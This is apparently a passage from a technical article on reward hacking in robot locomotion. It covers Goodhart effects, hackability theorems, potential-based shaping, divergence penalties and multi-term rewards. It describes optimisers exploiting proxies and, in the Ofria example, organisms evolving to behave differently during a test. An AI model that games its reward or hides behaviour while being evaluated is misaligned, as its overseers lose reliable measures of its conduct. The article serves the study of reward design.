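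Another restriction, noted in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), is that an agent has to bring about the observations that fool its evaluator, whereas researchers who attack an image classifier can usually feed it any picture they like. To be rewarded for a speed of one metre per second, a walking policy has to make its simulated body move at that speed, whether by walking or through a simulator flaw.

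Most searches for walking policies also work by making small changes. Suppose an exploit needs ten settings, each with ten possible values, so one combination in ten billion works. If every correct setting raises the score a little, the search can find the right values one at a time in at most 100 trials. If the score does not change until all ten are correct, the search does little better than guessing. An attacker who understood the simulator could go straight to the right combination in either case.

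An exploit is harder to find when the search must first pass through lower scores, but the search may still find it. Lehman and colleagues describe experiments by Richard Lenski and others with Avida, a system of self-copying computer programs. About half of the populations evolved a complex function that checks whether two 32-bit numbers are equal. In two cases, the route to that function included mutations that halved fitness.

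Selection can produce behaviour that resembles deceit. Charles Ofria wanted to prevent a population of digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster. He tested each mutant separately and eliminated any that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady at first, then rose, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the test's unchanging inputs and stop replicating during the test. When Ofria varied the inputs, the organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up replication, so some of them passed. He finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent.

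This could happen without any organism understanding the test, because Ofria's procedure eliminated those that revealed their speed, and fast replication helped the others to spread. A walking policy trained on one score doesn't face both pressures. A designer who repeatedly discards policies that look wrong on video and retrains creates a mild version of them, since policies must then both score well in training and look right.

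W(c) is therefore too strict for a walking reward. A fairer test would take the minimum only over the high-scoring policies the search is likely to reach, but a designer seldom knows before training which those are.

### Extremal and adversarial Goodhart effects

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) sets out four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law and credits them to Manheim and Garrabrant.

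In regressional Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so the proxy probably overrates the highest scorer somewhat. In causal Goodhart, the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not affect it. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers may be both longer and better, but making an answer longer does not improve it. Similarly, even if good walkers lift their feet, keeping a foot in the air for longer does not necessarily improve a robot's walk.

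Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation goes beyond the range in which the proxy and the goal are correlated. Average speed may be a fair sign of walking among bodies of ordinary height, but among very tall bodies it is a sign of falling. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises adversarial Goodhart as involving adversaries who try to game the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes this as a policy actively manipulating the proxy, and did not expect to see it in its experiments because the models were not powerful enough.

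By these definitions, Sims's falling creatures are an extremal case. Their small networks contained nothing that represented the speed test. The same is true of a policy that drags a leg because no term in its reward discourages it.

The distinction affects how well a designer should expect repairs to work. A human adversary can study a repair and plan a way around it, but a search that restarts from random candidates carries over nothing from the old reward, so the repair only has to withstand whatever the new run reaches. A search that had never used Krčah's first jumping measure would presumably still have found the flipping poles that look like a clever reply to the second.

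It also suggests a different defence, which is to keep the search within the range where the reward is reliable. A designer can limit the height of evolved bodies, or restrict how far the joints move when training a policy. It is hard to know where that range ends. *Embedded Agency* notes that extremal effects are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because behaviour changes sharply, as it did in four of Pan and colleagues' nine cases.

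### Avoiding agents that look for flaws

Some AI alignment researchers think that making evaluators harder to fool is the wrong aim. They object to designs in which one part of a system searches for plans that another part will rate highly. The more plans such a system considers, the more strongly it selects for errors that inflate the ratings. If all plans are equally good and the errors in their ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the highest-rated of 10 plans is overrated by about 1.5 points on average, and the highest-rated of 1,000 by about 3.2.

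The researchers would instead build an agent that aims at the result. An agent that wanted to cross a room would have no reason to choose a plan that only fooled its own estimate of the distance covered, whereas an agent that wanted a high estimate would. MIRI gives a similar rule for advanced AI: a system should never run a search that will hurt its makers if the search finds something. One objection is that giving an agent exactly the right goal may be as unrealistic as building a perfect evaluator. Defenders answer that the goal can be slightly wrong, because the agent would not be looking for the errors in it.

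This objection concerns how a trained agent chooses between plans, and its proponents explicitly exclude the use of rewards to shape an agent during training. It therefore does not apply directly to most walking policies. ANYmal's policy, for example, does not compare plans or estimate its own reward. A controller that simulates several possible movements and picks the one with the highest score would be closer to what they criticise.

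The training algorithm, however, does search for high scores. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) explains that an evaluator is more likely to be exploited when it directly supplies the training signal, as a locomotion reward does. Designers who want to train a policy by trial and error need this search, but they can keep it from reaching some exploits.

MIRI's dialogue illustrates this approach with stored passwords. An ordinarily cautious programmer encrypts the password file and hides the key, and may add more keys. A better design stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form that the system can use to check a login but cannot turn back into the password. A thief who reads the file then has no password to enter.

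Sims's settling phase works in a similar way, whereas a penalty on height would have needed the right weight for every body shape. The fusion researchers also decided against a penalty. They took the strained coils out of the policy's control and retrained it. The new policy controlled the plasma without straining the machine.

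## Can a reward be proved safe to optimise?

Sims could design his settling phase because he had already watched creatures fall over. A mathematical proof would be more useful than such a repair because it could also cover exploits that nobody has seen. Researchers have proved several results about when a proxy is safe to optimise. The best-known result is mostly negative, and the positive ones depend on conditions that a search for a new gait seldom meets.

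### When two rewards disagree

Joar Skalse and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a proxy with the true reward by looking at how each ranks policies. With R(π) as the proxy total and V(π) as the true total, the two rewards are hackable if some pair of policies π and π′ has

R(π) < R(π′) and V(π) > V(π′).

Two rewards are unhackable if moving from one policy, π, to another, π′, can never raise the score while lowering the true reward. A tie under either reward does not count as a disagreement, so a change that raises the score and leaves the true reward the same does not make the rewards hackable.

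Suppose a robot can do only three things, and its designer is considering two proxies.

| Behaviour | True reward | Proxy A: distance covered | Proxy B: proper walking only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Stand | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Fall forward | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Proxy A is hackable. Falling forward covers a little ground, so it scores higher than standing, but the designer prefers standing. Proxy B gives standing and falling the same score. That omits one of the designer's preferences but reverses none of them, so proxy B is unhackable for these three behaviours.

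The definition counts every possible move from one policy to another, whether or not a search would make it. Skalse and colleagues chose it because the outcome of reinforcement learning is hard to predict. They mention Half-Cheetah, a simulated runner that researchers often use as a test. A better-tuned algorithm found a cartwheel that beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator.

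### Why random behaviour rules out a guarantee

Proxy B passes only because the robot is limited to three options. If the robot can also choose between them at random, proxy B is hackable. A robot that walks in one trial out of five and falls in the other four averages 2 points under both the proxy and the true reward. Standing earns 0 under the proxy and 4 under the true reward, so the proxy ranks the unreliable walker above the robot that stands, although the designer prefers the one that stands.

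Changing the score for standing helps only if the designer gets it exactly right. Suppose the proxy gives x points for standing, and still gives 10 for walking and 0 for falling. A robot that walks with probability p and otherwise falls earns an average of 10p under both rewards. If x is less than 4, then for any p between x/10 and 0.4 this robot scores higher than standing under the proxy, but the designer prefers standing. If x is more than 4, then for any p between 0.4 and x/10 standing scores higher under the proxy, but the designer prefers the robot that sometimes walks. The two rewards agree for every p only when x = 4, which makes the proxy identical to the true reward.

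The general theorem has the same form. If two rewards are unhackable over all policies, including those that choose actions at random, they rank every policy identically, unless one of them gives every policy the same score.

The coin-toss argument does not quite prove this for a walking policy, which makes a random choice at every step and cannot pick one behaviour at the start of a trial and stick to it. A robot that tosses a coin at every step to decide between left and right will dither instead of keeping to the direction chosen by a single toss. The full proof therefore describes a policy by its visit counts, which record how often the robot takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The total reward is the sum of each visit count multiplied by the reward for that state and action. For example, without discounting, 60 steps of walking at 0.8 points each and 40 steps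 of standing at 0.1 points each give a total of 52 points.

Because total reward is a plain sum, all visit counts with the same proxy total lie on a flat surface, as do all those with the same true total. If the two surfaces cross at an angle, moving into a wedge between them raises the proxy total and lowers the true total. If a policy sometimes tries every action, small changes to its action probabilities can shift the visit counts in any direction the physics allows, including into the wedge. The wedge disappears only if the surfaces coincide, and the two rewards then rank policies identically.

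The theorem still holds if the set contains only good policies, meaning those that score within a fixed margin of the best, however small the margin. It also holds for policies that pick one action almost all of the time. However, the proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, while a real robot's joint angles vary continuously.

For a finite list of policies, by contrast, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither a copy of the true reward nor a constant, provided that at least two of the policies behave differently. Such a proxy can be found by changing the true reward gradually until two policies tie, and stopping before their order reverses. In the table, lowering the score for standing from 4 to 0 gives proxy B in this way. An engineer choosing between ten finished gaits has a finite list, with 45 pairs to check, but someone who can already judge all ten has little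 need of a proxy.

The paper also uses a house-cleaning robot to show when a proxy can safely leave requirements out. If a policy either meets or fails each requirement, omitting some is safe when the omitted ones are worth less in total than any single one that remains. If a designer values following the velocity command at 5 points, a level body at 1 and lifted feet at 1, a reward for following the command alone is unhackable. But the same proxy is hackable if following the command is worth only 1.5 points. It gives a higher score to a tilted robot that drags its feet across the room than to one that marches on the spot with a level body, although the designer values the first at 1.5 points and the second at 2.

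Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It includes behaviours that score badly but would please the designer, and a search for high scores may never find them. For example, they say an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. Simple behaviours of this kind are more worrying because they can appear early in training. With proxy B, a robot might first learn to stand and then start to walk unreliably, which would raise its score but lower its true reward from 4 to 2.

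A hackable reward does not always lead to an exploit. In the table, for example, walking still scores highest under both proxies. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every policy and every path the search might take, but it does not show how often searches go wrong. The paper concludes that designers have to prevent reward hacking by limiting either the policies available to the search or the optimisation itself.

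### The bicycle that rode in circles

Designers often add bonuses to a reward to guide the search when success is rare at first. This is called reward shaping, and an optimiser can exploit a carelessly designed bonus.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, the program received a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles near the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

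Suppose the bonus is one point for every metre gained, with no penalty for metres lost, and the goal is a kilometre away. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, the bicycle gets about 60 metres closer during one half of the lap and moves the same distance away during the other half, so each 188-metre lap earns about 60 points. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points once, so without discounting, circling has earned more after 17 laps.

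Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid this problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step, where s is the state before the step, s′ is the state after it and γ is the discount factor. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal and there is no discounting, the bicycle earns a point for every metre gained and pays one for every metre lost. A lap of the circle then earns nothing.

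Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on this result, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a small example. A bicycle moves along a row of four positions that leads to a goal. It loses 1 point for each move along the row and earns 100 for the move into the goal. The designer then adds 3 points for each step forward, either as a plain bonus or through a potential that rises by 3 from one position to the next.

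| Move | Base reward | With plain bonus | With potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step forward | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| One step back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Forward and back again | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| Into the goal | +100 | +100 | +100 |

With the plain bonus, the bicycle gains a point every time it goes forward and back, so it can score more by never arriving. If the designer uses the potential instead, the bicycle loses 2 points on each round trip, as it did under the original reward.

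The same cancellation happens over a whole trial. Each step adds the potential of the new state and subtracts that of the old one, so everything in between drops out. What remains after T steps is

γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state).

In a full 20-second ANYmal trial, γᵀ is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.00004, so the first part is almost zero. The second part depends only on where the robot started. Shaping therefore changes every policy's total by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. If a fall ends the trial after two seconds, γᵀ is still 0.37, so the designer has to set the potential to zero at the end of a trial. Otherwise, the robot may gain reward from where it is when it falls.

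Ng and colleagues also proved conversely that, rescaling aside, any other kind of change to the reward can make a worse policy come out best in some environment. A designer who makes such a change therefore needs to know more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the work by characterising all the transformations that preserve the best policies.

### Why this kind of shaping cannot repair a reward

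A potential-based bonus never changes the ranking of policies, so it cannot correct a wrong ranking. If a heavy torque penalty makes standing still outscore walking, no such bonus can make walking score higher. If a reward scores a clean trot and a leg-dragging trot equally, they will still score equally after shaping. An engineer who adds a symmetry term to stop a robot dragging its leg wants the ranking to change, so the term cannot be potential-based, and it carries the usual risk of new exploits.

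Some learning algorithms keep an estimate of how much reward will follow each action. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that adding potential-based rewards has the same effect on these algorithms' updates as starting with different estimates based on the potential. The designer is therefore giving the algorithm a first guess, while the base reward still determines what it should end up learning.

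In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) tested potential-based rewards on a simulated humanoid learning to run. They rewarded an upright torso, a body height of 0.6 metres and symmetrical legs, adding these three posture terms either directly or as potentials. Using potentials sped up learning only marginally, but the results depended much less on the terms' weights, which made the terms easier to tune.

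They also had to give up the exact guarantee. Discounting inside the shaping term made learning unstable, so they set γ to 1 there and kept 0.99 for the rest of the training. The effect of this is easy to calculate:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + 0.01Φ(s′).

The part in brackets is proper potential-based shaping. The remainder is an ordinary posture reward worth 1 per cent of the potential. At the weights used, this remainder adds at most 0.06 points a step, while matching the commanded speed earns up to 10, so it could reverse the ranking of two policies only if their scores were already close.

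### Staying near a policy whose behaviour is known

A weaker guarantee applies to policies that stay within the range where the proxy is reliable. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define this range using a base policy π₀, such as an existing controller. They think designers usually choose a proxy by imagining ordinary behaviour and finding a measure that correlates with what they want. For example, average speed is a reasonable measure of traffic flow when people drive normally.

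In their definition, a proxy must have a positive correlation ρ with the true reward over the states and actions that occur under π₀. It may be very wrong about states and actions that never occur under π₀. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than π₀. Avoiding reward hacking in this sense is a weaker requirement than unhackability, since a mediocre policy passes if it earns at least as much true reward as π₀.

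Their training method maximises the proxy reward minus a penalty for departing from π₀:

R(π) − λ√χ², where λ = σ√(1 − ρ²).

Here R(π) is the average proxy reward per step, with later steps discounted, and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under π₀. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how differently the two policies spend their time. If m(s,a) is the share of time that the new policy spends in state s taking action a, and m₀(s,a) is the share for π₀, then

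χ² = Σ m(s,a)²/m₀(s,a) − 1.

It is zero when the two policies behave identically and grows quickly when the new policy often does something that π₀ rarely did. The penalty shrinks as the correlation approaches 1.

The penalty comes from a theorem that gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. With both rewards measured in standard deviations under π₀,

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)) / ρ.

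Suppose the correlation is 0.6 and π₀ hops 1 per cent of the time. A new policy that hops half the time, and otherwise behaves as π₀ does when not hopping, has a χ² of about 24. Its proxy reward must rise by 3.9 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any improvement. If π₀ hopped only 0.1 per cent of the time, the rise would have to be 12.6 standard deviations.

A simpler penalty, common in chatbot training, compares the actions that the two policies choose in the same state. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty of this kind can give a comparable guarantee, because small differences in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin each time eventually took the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Similarly, a slight change in every joint target may be enough to make a walking robot fall.

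They tested both penalties on five tasks. Three (traffic, Covid policy and insulin dosing) came from Pan and colleagues, though here the insulin proxy was the cost of treatment and the true reward was the patient's health. In the fourth, a chatbot was trained on a small language model's ratings, and a larger model supplied the true reward. In the fifth, a robot watered tomatoes on a grid but could also score by standing in a sprinkler, where every plant appeared to be watered. The table gives each method's true reward with chi-squared penalties, and higher is better.

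| Task | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on time spent | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Covid policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same as actions | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

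Training on the proxy alone did worse than the base policy in every task. Adding the penalty on time spent led to an improvement over the base policy in every task, although a small one for Covid policy. These results are somewhat optimistic because the penalty strength was the one that gave the most true reward, and a designer who has only the proxy could not choose it that way.

### Training against the worst plausible reward

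Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that weakness and take the adversary comparison literally. They consider the set C of all reward functions that have the right correlation with the proxy under the reference policy, their name for π₀. The true reward could be any of these, so they train the policy to do as well as possible under the least favourable one:

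max over π of [ min over V in C of V(π) ].

This method holds the behaviour fixed and looks for the worst reward, whereas the worst-case test W(c) held the reward fixed and looked for the worst behaviour. The worst reward gives low values to whatever the new policy does more often than the reference policy, as far as the correlation allows.

The inner minimum has an exact solution. If every reward has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, the policy's worst-case reward is

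ρR(π) − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − R(π)²).

This formula resembles the earlier penalty but gives a more exact figure. With a correlation of 0.6, a proxy gain of 2 standard deviations and a χ² of 5, the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues guarantees an improvement of at least 0.35 standard deviations, and the new formula guarantees at least 0.40. Both reach zero when χ² is 6.25. The two always reach zero at the same point, so the new formula never guarantees an improvement where the older bound does not.

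A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of terms, as most locomotion rewards are, and that the terms are known but the weights are not. The opponent can then change only the weights, and its choice shows the designer which terms a policy neglects. This version's advantage shrank when Liu and colleagues scored policies with terms missing from training. An engineer who never thought to include a term for leg-dragging would face the same problem.

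They used the same five tasks. Because the true correlation is unknown in practice, they tried several values and for each task kept the one with the best worst-case result: 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for Covid policy, 0.9 for insulin, and 0.4 for the chatbot and tomato tasks. The choice matters because the penalty, relative to the proxy reward, is more than six times as heavy at 0.3 as at 0.9.

Their policies had better worst-case rewards than those of the earlier method and did about as well on the true reward. The first result is not surprising, since the method optimises worst-case reward. A more independent test scored the trained policies, without further training, on 1,000 random sets of weights at each of several correlation levels. In the traffic and Covid tasks, the first version had the highest average score and the least variation over a wide range of correlations.

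### Why a new gait falls outside the guarantee

Both theorems require that the new policy does only things the reference policy also did. If it does anything else, χ² is infinite, and nothing in the reference data limits how bad the true reward might be. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this. Their worst-case scores leave out trials in which a policy visited states or actions that the reference policy had not covered, which are the trials where the worst case has no limit. They report the share of unseen behaviour separately.

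None of the five tasks involves legs, and finding a gait is a particularly difficult case. If the reference policy is a slow trot that always keeps at least two feet on the ground, then a pronk, which lifts all four feet at once, is infinitely far from it. The penalty is the same whether or not the designer would want the pronk.

Randomness in the reference policy makes the divergence finite, but it can still be far too large for the bound to be useful. A policy with some noise in every joint target could in theory do anything. But if one step of the new gait needs all twelve of a quadruped's joint targets to be at least two standard deviations from their usual values in particular directions, the reference policy will produce that step by chance about once in 5 × 10¹⁹ attempts.

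In practice, both methods estimate the divergence with a second neural network, which learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. Liu and colleagues found that policies from the earlier method still reached unfamiliar states because this network had too little training, and that training it more reduced the problem. They detected no unfamiliar behaviour in the Covid and insulin tasks, but suspect that the network may have missed rare events.

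A designer also needs a suitable reference policy. A robot running an untrained policy spends most of its time on the floor, so a correlation measured under that policy has little bearing on walking. A controller that already walks well gives a more useful correlation, but the penalty then keeps the new policy close to the old gait. The method is therefore useful for making a trusted trot use less torque, but of little use for training a robot to walk for the first time.

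## What do the many-term rewards of today's walking robots leave open, and how are the gaps closed?

Engineers have no usable guarantee for a new gait, so they add a reward term for each behaviour they want to stop. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) report that rewards for earlier four-legged robots had between 6 and 14 terms, and that tuning the weights often takes several months. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026) used 19 terms for the four-legged Unitree Go1.

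A new reward term closes the gap that its designer has seen, but its shape or its effect on the other terms may open another. It also does not constrain any joint that the formula leaves out.

### What a short reward allows

Ha and colleagues report that a standard simulated humanoid rewarded for walking forward often swings its joints back and forth at high frequency while its body glides along. The movement depends on peculiarities of the simulator and would fail on a real robot.

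Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, measured a similar gait. They trained a four-legged Unitree A1 in simulation with reward terms only for speed and turning. The policy moved the robot by vibrating its feet violently against the ground, a gait that exploited inaccuracies in the simulated physics. They compared this policy with one trained on 13 more hand-designed terms, taken from Rudin and colleagues' work, and with another trained on a "style reward" learned from recordings of a dog.

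| Commanded speed (m/s) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual speed, speed and turning terms only | 0.42 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 1.61 |
| Actual speed, with 13 more terms | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1.28 | 1.67 |
| Actual speed, with style reward | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 1.52 |
| Cost of transport, speed and turning terms only | 14.03 | 8.00 | 6.05 | 5.18 |
| Cost of transport, with 13 more terms | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
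| Cost of transport, with style reward | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.12 |

The cost of transport is power divided by the product of weight and speed. At a cost of 1, moving the robot one metre takes as much mechanical energy as lifting it one metre. At the lowest speed, the vibrating robot used enough energy per metre to lift itself 14 metres.

At three of the four speeds, the vibrating policy followed the command more closely than either alternative, so an engineer who looked only at tracking error would have chosen it. Escontrela and colleagues considered it too violent to try on the real robot. The policy learned to vibrate because the reward did not penalise effort and the simulator let vibration move the body forward.

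A short reward can also leave out posture. In the version of the simulated runner HalfCheetah described in *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022), each step earns

r = v − 0.1|a|²,

where v is forward speed and a is the policy's output. Every trial lasts 1,000 steps, with no termination rule. Nothing in the formula or the trial depends on which way up the body is.

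*Novel Policy Seeking with Constrained Optimization* (2020) reports that PPO's policies for HalfCheetah always ran with the head down. A method designed to find new kinds of policy produced head-down, head-up and level gaits, and its policies ran much faster than PPO's. The reward therefore allowed PPO's head-down gait but did not favour it over all others, and PPO did not get past it. Most of the PPO policies for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, learned to jump as far as possible and fall down, which also scored relatively poorly.

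### A penalty for each bad habit

Designers usually close gaps in a reward by adding another penalty or bonus. For example, Ha and colleagues note that designers penalise joint acceleration to prevent jitter, and penalise hard impacts to prevent stomping.

Dowdy and Chagas Vaz added some of their terms after watching earlier policies fail. Some policies drove joints to their limits for a single step, so the researchers gave the joint-limit penalty a weight of 100, the largest in the formula. Others scraped the robot's calves along the ground while it walked backwards, so the researchers added penalties for calf and thigh contact. The final policy drove the real Go1 at up to 2 metres per second, and the robot stayed on its feet through three increasingly hard kicks.

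Penalties also affect one another. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated robot whose initial reward has two terms, one for moving forward at more than 1 metre per second and one for using little torque. The robot bumps the ground with parts other than its feet, slips, and does not trot. They then fix these problems in order, as an engineer might. The table shows seven of the ten policies they trained this way.

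| Latest change | Velocity reward | Body contact | Foot slip (m/s) | Mismatch with a trot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| Body-contact penalty, weight 1 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Weight raised to 100 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 2.10 | 0.50 |
| Weight raised to 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 1.23 | 0.49 |
| Slip penalty, weight 10,000 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Slip weight cut to 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
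| Gait penalty, weight 10,000 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Raising the contact penalty from 1 to 100 nearly ended the bumping but more than doubled the slipping. The heaviest slip penalty ended most of the slipping but made the robot worse at its main task. The engineer then reduced that penalty and added one for the gait, and a little slipping returned. A penalty only subtracts from the total reward, so the search will still favour a habit that gains more through other terms than the penalty removes.

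### A velocity term with a flat top

The main term, which rewards velocity, can itself reward a robot for not following commands. Bora trained a simulated humanoid with the usual bell-shaped version of this term, and the robot crept forward every time it was told to stand still.

For a command of zero, the term is

r = exp(−v²/s²),

where v is the speed of the drift. With s = 0.5, a drift of 0.2 metres per second earns exp(−0.16) = 0.85, so the robot keeps 85 per cent of the reward for standing still.

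The bell is flat at its peak. For small speeds its height is about 1 − v²/s², so halving the drift cuts the loss to a quarter. If drifting also has a benefit proportional to its speed, halving the drift only halves that benefit, so at a low enough speed the benefit is greater than the loss. Bora suggests that such a benefit exists, because a robot may balance more easily by stepping slightly forward than by standing still.

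The following table uses an assumed value of 0.4 points per metre per second for this benefit. Bora's repair subtracts 1.5 points for each metre per second whenever the command is zero.

| Drift (m/s) | Loss from velocity term | Benefit for balance | Net gain | Net gain with linear cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.004 | +0.004 | −0.011 |
| 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.020 | +0.010 | −0.065 |
| 0.1 | 0.039 | 0.040 | +0.001 | −0.149 |
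| 0.2 | 0.148 | 0.080 | −0.068 | −0.368 |

Without the linear cost, the best policy drifts at about 0.05 metres per second. In general, a small benefit of b points per metre per second leads to a drift of about bs²/2. A narrower bell would reduce the drift but not end it, and would give almost no guidance to a robot far from its commanded speed. With s = 0.1, a robot that stands still when it should walk at one metre per second earns e⁻¹⁰⁰.

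The linear penalty gives the reward a sharp peak at zero speed, so standing still is best as long as drifting gains less than 1.5 points per metre per second. In Bora's tests, the repair cut the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second.

The penalty applies only when the robot should stand. While it walks, the velocity term is still flat at its peak, so a similar benefit could hold it slightly off the commanded speed. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz, like Escontrela and colleagues, avoid a flat peak at every speed by using exp(−|c − v|), without the square. A linear penalty might also discourage useful movements, such as a step to recover from a push. Bora's robot fell more often after a push when standing than when walking, but nothing shows that the penalty was the reason.

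This single-author study followed one line of policies, each trained starting from the one before, with one random seed and no real robot. The argument about the flat peak holds for any reward of this shape, but the amount of drift could be quite different on another robot.

### A joint that no term mentions

In a second example, Bora dropped the penalty on turning the waist for training on rough terrain, because the penalty came from settings for a different robot that turns with its hips. The humanoid's waist then turned to its 45-degree limit and stayed there for every step.

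There was no sign of trouble in the training log. The policy with the twisted waist had an average reward of 27.4 and fell in 2.8 per cent of trials, compared with 25.7 and 5.3 per cent for the corrected policy. The two rewards are not strictly comparable because they come from different formulas.

A joint can end up at its limit even if the reward favours that position only weakly. Suppose turning the waist brings a side benefit of 0.1 points per radian. With nothing opposing it, the best angle is the joint's limit of 45 degrees (0.785 radians), even though the whole benefit there is only 0.08 points. If the designer subtracts a penalty of μq², where q is the angle in radians, the best angle within the joint's range becomes 0.1/(2μ). A weight μ of 1 brings the waist back to about 3 degrees, but with any weight below about 0.064 it stays at the limit.

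A penalty that starts only at the limit would change little, because the waist could settle at 44 degrees. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz use such a penalty, but they also penalise each joint's deviation from its normal position.

Bora's final version gives the waist its own command, a target angle of up to 0.7 radians either way that is zero half of the time. The reward is highest when the waist matches the target, so the waist can no longer rest at its limit. However, the new term is another bell, with s = 0.2 radians, and an error of 3 degrees reduces it by only about 7 per cent. When Bora replayed an early policy trained with a waist target, a 34-degree command produced angles between 28 and 36 degrees.

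### Limits in place of penalties

Kim and colleagues replace most penalties with constraints. Their reward has only three terms, for following the command, saving torque and moving smoothly. Another 11 requirements become limits. For example, joints must stay within range, only the feet should touch the ground, and on four-legged robots the points of contact may slide at no more than 0.2 metres per second on average. The search looks for the policy with the highest total reward J(π) that satisfies

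Cₖ(π) ≤ dₖ for every constraint k,

where Cₖ is the expected total of a cost and dₖ is its limit.

For each constraint, the training algorithm adds log(dₖ − Cₖ)/t to the objective, with t = 100. The slope of this barrier is 1/(t × margin), where the margin, dₖ − Cₖ, is the distance left before the limit. At a margin of 1 the slope is 0.01, and at a margin of 0.01 it is 1. The barrier therefore barely affects a policy well inside its limits, but the slope grows without bound as the policy approaches one. An untrained policy breaks many limits, so the algorithm first sets them just above the policy's current costs and tightens them as the policy improves.

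In the slipping-robot example, the engineer needed three rounds with constraints and nine with penalties. The final policy with constraints was also slightly better, with a velocity reward of 0.92 and a slip of 0.09 metres per second. Here too, the first constraint had a side effect. It stopped the body contact, but slipping rose from 1.10 to 1.44 metres per second. The next constraint fixed the slipping without bringing back the contact. The number of rounds depends on how the imagined engineer chooses weights, so a luckier or more experienced one might have reduced the difference.

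Results on whole robots are stronger evidence. Kim and colleagues trained policies for six four-legged robots and the humanoid Atlas, with masses from 11 to 135 kilograms. They adjusted only one reward weight between robots, but had to change several limits to suit each robot's size and shape. Two of the four-legged robots walked over slippery hills, stairs and loose planks. In about 25 minutes of sensor data from one of them, Raibo, 0.7 per cent of joint angles were out of range, well below the 2.5 per cent allowed.

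The remaining reward terms still needed tuning. With its original squared-error velocity term, Raibo followed commands with an average error of 0.50, against 0.36 under a reward of 12 terms and no constraints. A bell-shaped term and new weights cut the error to 0.37, but the robot used 19 per cent more torque. Kim and colleagues attribute the improvement to the bell's steeper slope near zero error, but at equal weight a bell is no steeper there than a squared error. They also raised the velocity weight twentyfold and the torque weight only sixfold, which may explain more of the change.

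A constraint still allows any behaviour within its limit. Raibo's policy acts 100 times a second, so a 2.5 per cent limit on body contact allows contact in two or three control steps every second. The gait constraint is looser. It compares each foot's contact with a planned rhythm and allows an average mismatch of 0.25. A dragged foot breaks the rhythm only during the half of each cycle when it should be in the air, and it is one of four feet, so it adds 0.125 to the average. The gait constraint alone would therefore allow the leg-dragging that Rudin and colleagues saw in ANYmal. Kim and colleagues also constrain slipping, foot clearance and left-right symmetry, and their four-legged robots lifted their feet by 8 to 11 centimetres on average.

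Someone also has to think of each constraint. To stop Atlas from walking with its legs too far apart, Kim and colleagues set the range of its hip joints by hand after watching videos of the robot online. The barrier also has its own settings, including t. When t was 1,000, the barrier's effect was concentrated so close to the limit that unwanted bouncing and tilting ended up at 0.45, above the limit of 0.35. When t was 10, the policy stayed well within its limits but followed commands less well.

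### Varied ground under a simple reward

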